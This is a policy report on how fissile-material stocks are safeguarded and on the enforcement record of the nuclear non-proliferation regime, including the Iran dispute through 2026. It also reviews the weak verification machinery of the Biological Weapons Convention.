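The best public estimates of fissile material stocks come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an expert group that includes Friess and colleagues. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, excluding material still in used fuel.

| | Total (tonnes) | In weapons or available for them | Under international safeguards or monitoring |
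|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | about 8 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 165 |

Less than a tenth of the material is therefore under any international check. That share includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but probably no longer inspects, so the real share may be smaller. States without nuclear weapons, where the IAEA does most of its work, own about 3% of the total.

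In the five recognised nuclear powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses what to inspect from lists that those governments offer. In India, Israel and Pakistan it checks only particular facilities and materials, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India has an estimated 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium that the International Panel on Fissile Materials doesn't count as directly available for weapons, and only 0.4 tonnes of it is under safeguards.

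Full inspections would accomplish less in these countries than elsewhere, since a government that already has an arsenal gains little by secretly diverting another 8 kg of plutonium. But thieves could still take material from unsafeguarded stocks, and a large reserve lets a government enlarge its arsenal quickly. Russia has about 88 of the 140 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons, and the United States about 38.

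Outsiders are also learning less about these stocks. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), China last declared its civilian plutonium for the end of 2016, reporting 40.9 kg, and had filed nothing for later years by March 2026. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that the last treaty requiring the United States and Russia to exchange data on their deployed strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

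Earlier promises to shrink the stocks are also breaking down. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement with the United States to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, nine years after suspending it. The United States had already ended its disposal programme that May and offered the plutonium to industry. France plans to reuse material from warheads it retired in the 1990s if it needs new warheads.

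A treaty to stop producing fissile material for weapons would at least keep military stocks from growing. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993, and two years later the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for talks. The Conference, which now has 65 members and acts only by consensus, has never negotiated a text. Pakistan has been the most persistent opponent since 2009. It argues that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stocks. The nuclear powers with large stocks prefer to leave existing material out of the treaty.

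The main obstacle is probably this bargaining problem, although the United States argued in 2004 that nobody could verify such a ban effectively. That objection looks weak, since production is easier to monitor than most military work. Britain, France, Russia and the United States have announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and China appears to have stopped without saying so. India and Pakistan are still producing it, and IPFM believes that Israel is too. The first draft of the final document at the 2026 NPT conference mentioned moratoriums on production, but negotiators later removed or weakened that wording, according to the United Nations.

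## How well have fissile-material rules been enforced?

North Korea is the only state that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear member and went on to build a bomb. That is a good record for a treaty with no enforcement body of its own, but it makes inspections look more effective than they were. Iraq, Libya and Syria also did secret nuclear work while they were members, and routine inspections uncovered none of it.

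### Iraq: inspectors in the wrong buildings

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret enrichment programme, which ran for about nine years without the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticing. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad roughly twice a year to check reactor fuel, but they did not enter the buildings there where scientists were doing undeclared work.

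Iraq's programme was exposed only because of a war. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm and gave inspectors access to any place they chose. A defector described large magnetic machines for separating uranium, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then dropped. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying such machines away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July. According to an IAEA record, Australia's delegate later called it the first such case in the treaty's history.

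Iraq had also planned to misuse material that the inspectors did know about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to turn the highly enriched fuel from its research reactors into a single bomb, and hoped to finish between two inspections.

By 1994 the IAEA had shipped the highly enriched uranium out of Iraq and destroyed the main plants. Enforcement worked, but it took a war and years of crippling sanctions. Later events gave other governments little reason to disarm as Iraq had. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later, and their own search teams found no revived programme either.

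### North Korea: caught early and never stopped

The inspectors' best detective work was in North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985 but took more than six years to accept inspections, although the treaty allows only 18 months. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch in 1990. Separated plutonium produces americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in samples wiped from surfaces at the plant showed when the plutonium had been separated. The samples pointed to several batches over several years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

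American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA had caught the false declaration less than a year after its first inspection.

The response was much weaker. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April 1993, but China opposed sanctions and the Council only called on North Korea to comply. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul in reply. In 1994 the Americans negotiated a freeze instead. North Korea stopped producing plutonium and suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, which were never finished.

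The freeze lasted eight years, ending after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors had first caught it. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and tightened them after later tests, but North Korea has now carried out six. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since April 2009, when North Korea expelled them again, as the agency's then director general recounted in Global Issues' *U.N. Agency Slams Nuclear Rogue Nations* (2011). SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

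The freeze was still worthwhile. In 1994 North Korea was building two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for about thirty bombs a year, and it never completed them. But the case supports Fearon's point that a slow response gives a cheater the same head start as slow detection.

### Libya, the Khan network and Syria

Like Iraq, Libya sought nuclear weapons, but it tried to buy what it needed rather than build it. From the late 1990s, A. Q. Khan's smuggling network sold Libya centrifuges, uranium and a bomb design. Libya's undeclared nuclear work began in the early 1980s, so it broke the rules for around two decades.

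British and American intelligence services, which had infiltrated Khan's network, discovered Libya's nuclear programme. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had already opened secret talks with Britain that March. He gave up the programme in December, and American aircraft and ships took the equipment away. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council in March 2004 "for information purposes only", according to Security Council Report's *UN IAEA Documents*, since Libya was already cooperating.

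Historians disagree about what persuaded Gaddafi to give up his nuclear weapons programme. The invasion of Iraq probably frightened him, but Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years before that. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya as proof that giving up such weapons invites attack.

Khan himself got off lightly. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. He spent five years under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

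In Syria, enforcement came before any official finding of a breach. Israel, which is outside the NPT, destroyed a building in the eastern desert in an air strike in September 2007. Seven months later the United States published intelligence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, suited to making plutonium and under construction since about 2001 with North Korean help. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, although Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. Syria refused further visits to the site. The IAEA's Board did not find Syria in breach until June 2011, and the Security Council took no action.

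### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa broke no safeguards agreement, because it built its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected a test site in the Kalahari desert. Pressure from the United States and others stopped the test, but South Africa continued the programme and completed six weapons. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled around 1990, joined the NPT in July 1991 and told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993.

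The IAEA then had to work out from old operating records how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made, and whether any was missing. It concluded that the figures were consistent. Inspectors could do this because the government gave them access to its records and former weapons sites, which North Korea had refused to do the previous month.

The treaty gave de Klerk a way to prove that he had disarmed, but it probably wasn't why he did so. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Soviet threat was fading and his government hoped to end its isolation. Critics suspect that his government also did not want a black majority government to inherit the bomb.

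### What counts as a breach

IAEA inspectors report what they find, and the 35 governments on the agency's Board then vote on whether it amounts to non-compliance. The Board has found six states non-compliant. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, and that such a finding does not prove that a state has a weapons programme.

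| State | Date of finding | Breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Secret enrichment | Inspectors dismantled the programme under UN orders |
| Romania | June 1992 | A tiny amount of plutonium separated under the former dictatorship | No penalty, as the new government had asked for the inspection |
| North Korea | April 1993 and February 2003 | Undeclared plutonium, then the expulsion of inspectors | First bomb test in 2006 |
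| Libya | March 2004 | Secret purchases and experiments | Libya gave up the programme |
| Iran | September 2005 | Undeclared enrichment and other work | UN sanctions from 2006, then the 2015 deal |
| Syria | June 2011 | Undeclared reactor | No action by the Security Council |
| Iran | June 2025 | Failure to explain undeclared material | Air strikes the next day, referral in September 2026 |

Politics also affects which cases reach a vote on non-compliance. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* describes breaches by South Korea and Egypt as effectively non-compliance, although the Board never called them that. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. Both governments cooperated after the breaches became known, and both were partners of the United States.

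### Iran: a deal that inspectors could verify

An exiled opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's first investigation ran until 2015 and a second began in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). The agency and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (AP, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Iran has always denied seeking a bomb.

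In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It promised that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kg of it. It put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and began applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In return, the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

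The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could force their return by vetoing that resolution.

Verification of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked, but it could not make either side keep its commitments. IAEA reports repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the deal's limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran waited a year and then began exceeding the limits one by one. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%.

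### From the finding to the war

By May 2025 the IAEA had spent six years asking Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Its report that month contained clear evidence of safeguards violations but no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety.

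Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia and China refuse to recognise the sanctions, so the clause used to restore them legally bypassed the veto but did not make those two governments cooperate. After the IAEA Board passed another resolution criticising Iran on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

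The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva. News agencies differ on whether they struck nuclear sites this time. On 3 March, the IAEA withdrew a claim that the Natanz site was undamaged, according to TRT World's *IAEA reverses stance, confirms damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (2026). AFP's *UN watchdog says no damage to Iran sites housing nuclear material* (2026) reported the agency's statement the next day that facilities containing nuclear material were unharmed.

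The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) largely confirms that the attacks hit nuclear sites. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant, a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor and a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Reports could differ because the agency does not class the Khondab plant as a nuclear facility, and because damage to an entrance is not the same as damage to the halls behind it.

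The heaviest fighting died down in April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president signed a 14-point memorandum. According to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the IAEA's November report, the final agreement was to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one method. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that a week after the signing, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

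### A referral after fifteen months

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. After finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the Board put off the report at five meetings to give Iran time to change course, according to the sponsors' statement published by the FCDO. On 9 September 2026 it voted for referral by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In 2005–06, the Board took a little over four months to move from a finding to a referral.

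The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council is unlikely to lead to much. Russia and China can veto any new measure, and they disputed the legal basis of the board's vote before it took place, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

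### The missing 440.9 kilograms

When the bombing began in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg, so that is roughly ten bombs' worth.

Uranium enriched to 60% is much closer to the usual weapons grade of 90% than it sounds. Natural uranium contains about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238 for every 100 atoms of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, about 67 of those 14,000 remain, and at 90% about 11. Enriching uranium to 60% therefore removes more than 99% of the unwanted uranium-238.

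The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared nuclear material, according to Director General Rafael Grossi's report of 13 November, GOV/2026/63. Bloomberg's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency doesn't know the location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a nuclear bomb, within a month. By early December 2026, it had been unable to check roughly ten such quantities for nearly eighteen months.

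That is not evidence that Iran is making a bomb. Some of the uranium may be buried under rubble, and the agency has said it believes more than 200 kg is still in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats suspect that the tunnels also contain an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 and no inspector has ever seen (Murphy and Götz, 2026, *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*). The agency had planned its first visit to the plant for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

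The strikes on Iran wrecked or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, and probably set back its production further than sanctions ever had. They also ended a system under which inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Nobody outside Iran can now tell whether the country is further from a bomb than before the strikes.

### Iran's reply

Iran answers that the attackers destroyed the basis for inspection. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, a speech to the Board on 9 September, Iran's ambassador Najafi (2026) argued that safe access to bombed sites was "materially impossible". He noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons, and cited rules of treaty law on impossibility and on a fundamental change of circumstances. He also said that bombs had struck safeguarded facilities again after the June memorandum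 collapsed, and that in 25 years the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

The argument is strong for the bombed sites while the threat of attack continues. On 4 September Trump told reporters that the United States might soon hit a fortified mountain site near Natanz. The first round of strikes came a day after the IAEA Board's finding, and the second came a day after an IAEA report of renewed activity near bombed sites. This timing makes admitting inspectors look like a much greater security risk to any government deciding whether to do so, though it doesn't show that inspectors helped the attackers choose targets.

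The argument is weaker for the rest of Iran's programme. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, and since the second war began it has had access only to those at Bushehr. The unexplained traces that led to the finding also predate the bombing. Najafi's claim that Iran has not suspended its obligations is hard to reconcile with the law its president signed in July 2025.

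Neither side had changed its position by the end of November. At the Board's meeting that month, the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to access (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

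### Three review conferences without a result

The same dispute caused the NPT's review conference to fail in May 2026. The final draft included the line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on language of this kind. Iran would not accept it, and objected that negotiators had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

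Different disputes had prevented agreement at the two previous conferences. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops were occupying. Because the conferences work by consensus, one government can block a text that nearly all the others would accept.

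The treaty survived earlier failures, but this one has probably damaged the bargain behind it. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) faults the five recognised nuclear powers for removing every passage that would have committed them to disarmament talks. Negotiators also cut a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, so the parties could not jointly criticise the only state that left the treaty and built a bomb.

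### Theft and smuggling

The rules also have to prevent theft. States reported 4,626 incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material to the IAEA between 1993 and 2025, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, and more than half of the thefts took place during transport.

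Feder (2026) explains in *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* that most of the lost or stolen items are radioactive sources from industry, medicine or laboratories. Such a source could contaminate a street but not cause a nuclear explosion. Of the 147 incidents reported in 2024, three were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use, and the motive for another 21 was unclear, according to IAEA (2025).

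Most known seizures of bomb material date from the years after the Soviet Union broke up. In one of the largest, Czech police found 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague in December 1994, about a tenth of a significant quantity. No public evidence suggests that any group has collected enough for a weapon. But the figures cover only incidents that governments noticed and chose to report, so a successful theft from a badly kept military store might not appear in them.

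### Why only nine?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Four of these (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the other five had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty existed.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu credit the treaty with making its members less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Because only willing states join, they estimated how inclined each government was to join treaties in general and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. This is better evidence than a simple count, but some bias may remain because a government's willingness to join treaties doesn't show whether it wants nuclear weapons. CSIS's warning about the small number of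 cases also applies.

Nicholas Miller gives more of the credit to American pressure. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that the threat of sanctions deters governments from starting weapons programmes, so it is misleading to judge sanctions by how rarely they have stopped programmes already under way. Once American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible, governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection no longer started programmes. Only isolated governments such as North Korea's went ahead, and sanctions could hurt them least. Miller finds this pattern in data on countries from 1950 to 2000. South Korea and Taiwan fit it well, since both had weapons programmes and gave them up under American pressure.

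Alliances discouraged proliferation with threats, but also with promises of American protection, which gave states less need for their own bomb. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with such guarantees were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The threat of sanctions has varied with American priorities. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Pakistan could already build a bomb by the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990.

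In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the nonproliferation treaty rests on a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop other countries, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. They say the two superpowers acted rather like a cartel, offering smaller states some benefits for joining and putting pressure on those that resisted. There is some historical support for this argument. In the 1960s the United States dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that would have brought West Germany closer to the weapons. Dropping it had been a central Soviet demand in the treaty talks.

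Sceptics reply that most governments never wanted a bomb. Bombs are expensive and can provoke a neighbour into building one too, and nearly all of the NPT's members have never had a serious weapons programme. Lack of demand surely explains why most of the 180-odd states without a bomb don't have one, but it explains less about the countries that had the skill and a reason to try. Sweden studied a bomb for two decades before dropping the idea in the 1960s, and Taiwan tried twice to build one.

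For those harder cases, the effects of the treaty and great-power pressure are difficult to separate, because each made the other more effective. Safeguards gave the United States a legal reason to object to a programme and sometimes the evidence, while its sanctions and alliances allowed it to impose consequences for a breach that the IAEA could not. Individual cases nevertheless suggest that the pressure mattered more. North Korea got its bomb even though inspectors had caught it, because China shielded it from early sanctions. Taiwan stopped because it could not risk losing American support. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the most worrying recent event for the treaty is the Board's vote of September 2026, in which Russia and China opposed the United States over whether to report a breach at all.

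## What do international rules on engineered biology require?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological work according to its purpose, so a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. For this reason, nobody can check germs the way IAEA inspectors check uranium, by weighing a plant's stock and knowing roughly how much missing material would matter.

### A ban on purposes

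Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. It lists no specific organisms, sets no numerical limit on quantities and does not mention research.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans organisms according to their purpose, so it covers even those that did not exist when it was negotiated. In August 2026 the Brazilian chairman of the current BWC talks pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The convention already forbids states to make such viruses as weapons.

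A breach of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is very hard to prove. In *Verifying the BWC*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Revill (2023) expects that evidence will often fall far short of "beyond reasonable doubt", so governments will have to make a political judgement. He lists warning signs such as secretive military laboratories, covert purchases of equipment and repeated refusals to answer questions, but a government with a legitimate programme to defend against biological weapons may show some of them too.

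There are also many laboratories to inspect. Revill cites a count of 51 laboratories at the highest level of containment, in 27 countries, about half of them smaller than a tennis court. Many more work at lower levels. Suppose that one of a thousand laboratories hides weapons work, and that inspectors would suspect that laboratory 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. After visiting all thousand, they would suspect about 51 laboratories, at most one of which would be hiding weapons work.

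A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia is the only country that has formally complained to the Council. Its complaint, in October 2022, concerned alleged American weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Its proposal for an investigation got two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions. The United States could have vetoed the investigation even if the charge had been true.

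### A depositary with a secret programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. Around the time it ratified the convention, it was setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that did some real medical work and also developed plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people in the late 1980s, according to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek.

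When anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They gave the same explanation when the United States asked in 1980, and in 1988 Soviet doctors repeated it to American scientists, several of whom found it plausible. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military site.

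Defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments challenged Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The experts saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts offered innocent explanations for all of it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

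Russia agreed that September to let British and American experts visit its biological sites, but the visits gradually stopped within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories. Patrick and Barton report that the American government believes Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes. Both countries deny it, and the convention offers no way to settle the question.

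### The protocol that the United States rejected

In the early 1990s, a group of government experts examined 21 ways of checking compliance, from reading scientific publications to interviewing laboratory staff. According to Revill, the group concluded that some of these methods could be useful in combination. From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a legally binding protocol on that basis. The protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some of them. A government that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation.

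On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would put commercial secrets and defensive research at risk. The American government also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

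Supporters replied that inspectors didn't need to catch every cheat to make cheating riskier and more expensive. Under the draft, a host could cover equipment or restrict access to protect its secrets, and chemical companies had been subject to international inspections since 1997. Some critics added that the United States had pressed for weaker visits during the talks and then complained that the result was weak.

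Biodefence work was another reason for American secrecy, besides patents. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret biodefence projects, including a small germ-production plant that the Pentagon had built from ordinary commercial equipment to see how easily a state or terrorist group could build one unnoticed. The project supported Mahley's point that small programmes are easy to hide. An American official would also not want to explain such work to a foreign inspector, which fits the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

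Mahley was probably right about small programmes, but a network of 30,000 people is much harder to disguise. Repeated visits to Biopreparat would have forced its managers to keep dozens of cover stories consistent for years. The protocol might therefore have been useful against another programme on the Soviet scale, which is the kind most able to produce weapons for a large war.

Several delegations wanted to continue the negotiations, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), but the talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal halted them.

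### Four people and an unpaid bill

Negotiators had expected the protocol to need about 250 staff and $30 million a year to carry out around 100 annual visits and inspections. Revill puts that cost at $53 million in 2023 prices, about 25 times what the convention spent that year but about an eighth of the IAEA's regular budget. The agency that inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention had $81.2 million for 2023 and spent $32.4 million of it on verification and inspections.

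The BWC has only its support unit, which opened with three staff after a 2006 conference and gained a fourth in 2022, according to BWPP, a network of groups that monitors the convention. The IAEA, by comparison, employs about 2,500 people. The parties to the BWC must renew the unit's mandate at each review conference, held every five years. In March 2017 they had paid so little of what they owed that there was money for staff contracts only until the end of April, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017).

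More money alone would not let anyone inspect a laboratory. But governments owe so little that poverty can't explain the arrears. Governments that wanted a stronger institution could have paid for a larger office and voluntary visits without waiting for the United States.

### Five days left in Geneva

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments dropped many of the more ambitious measures from a draft circulated a day before the conference ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. The group was to cover seven subjects, including compliance, scientific advances and help for poorer countries, and report before the next review conference in 2027.

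On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel doubts that AI alone can verify compliance but saw a rare political opening, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades.

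The American government made little use of that opportunity. It submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. At a lunchtime event on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and watch supply chains. He mentioned verification again only at the end, and did not connect it to AI. In August 2026 the American delegation questioned wording that would allow any future verification arrangement to be legally binding.

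AI might well find suspicious patterns in shipping records, publications and satellite images that human analysts would miss. It would still depend on what governments disclose or fail to hide, and the same purchases can supply a vaccine factory or a weapons plant. AI could help inspectors decide where to look, but they would need permission to enter the sites.

The working group missed its December 2025 deadline and met again in February and August 2026. By late August, delegates had agreed, formally or provisionally, on 93.5% of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their agreement, because any state can withdraw its consent to a paragraph until the whole text is adopted. Iran and Russia had raised objections in several sessions. The United States objected to letting non-parties such as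 the European Union pay into a fund for poorer countries.

Export controls have divided the parties for decades. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep the final decision on sales that might help a weapons programme. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as still deeply contested after the August session.

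The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode without a deal. A deal would create a panel to review new science, a system for matching poorer countries with donors, and another working group to discuss verification, but it would not introduce inspectors.

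Unanimity among so many governments is hard to reach. If each of the 189 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, all of them would accept it only about 15% of the time.

### The rules around the convention

Other rules touch parts of synthetic biology, but governments wrote most of them for different problems.

| Rule | Force | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
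| Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003 | Binding on more than 170 parties, not including the United States | Moving living modified organisms between countries, above all for release into the environment | Most work inside laboratories, and DNA on its own, which is not alive |
| WHO laboratory guidance | Advisory | Safe handling and secure storage of germs | Any duty to comply |
| Australia Group, founded in 1985 | Informal agreement among 42 countries and the EU | Export licences for listed germs, toxins and equipment | Work within a country, and exports from non-members such as China and Russia |
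| National lists of dangerous agents | Binding within each country | Who may hold named germs and toxins | New organisms that are not on the list, and countries without such a law |

The Cartagena Protocol lets a government assess a modified crop seed before the first shipment arrives for planting. It does much less about a modified virus that never leaves the laboratory where it was made. The WHO inspects the two laboratories that hold smallpox, but this is an exception that the American and Russian governments have agreed to.

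National rules can be strict. American laboratories that hold a listed germ must register, accept inspections and let the government vet their staff. But a list can miss something new, and in July 2026 the United States adopted a policy of judging the most dangerous research by its possible consequences. Officials must assess the risks before awarding public money, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. This gives the government strong leverage over universities, but less over companies that pay for their own experiments.

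Resolution 1540 is aimed at biological weapons in private hands, not at well-meaning scientists who take too large a risk. Scientists don't need approval from an international body to begin a dangerous experiment or publish the method in a journal. No international rule requires companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what they are selling.

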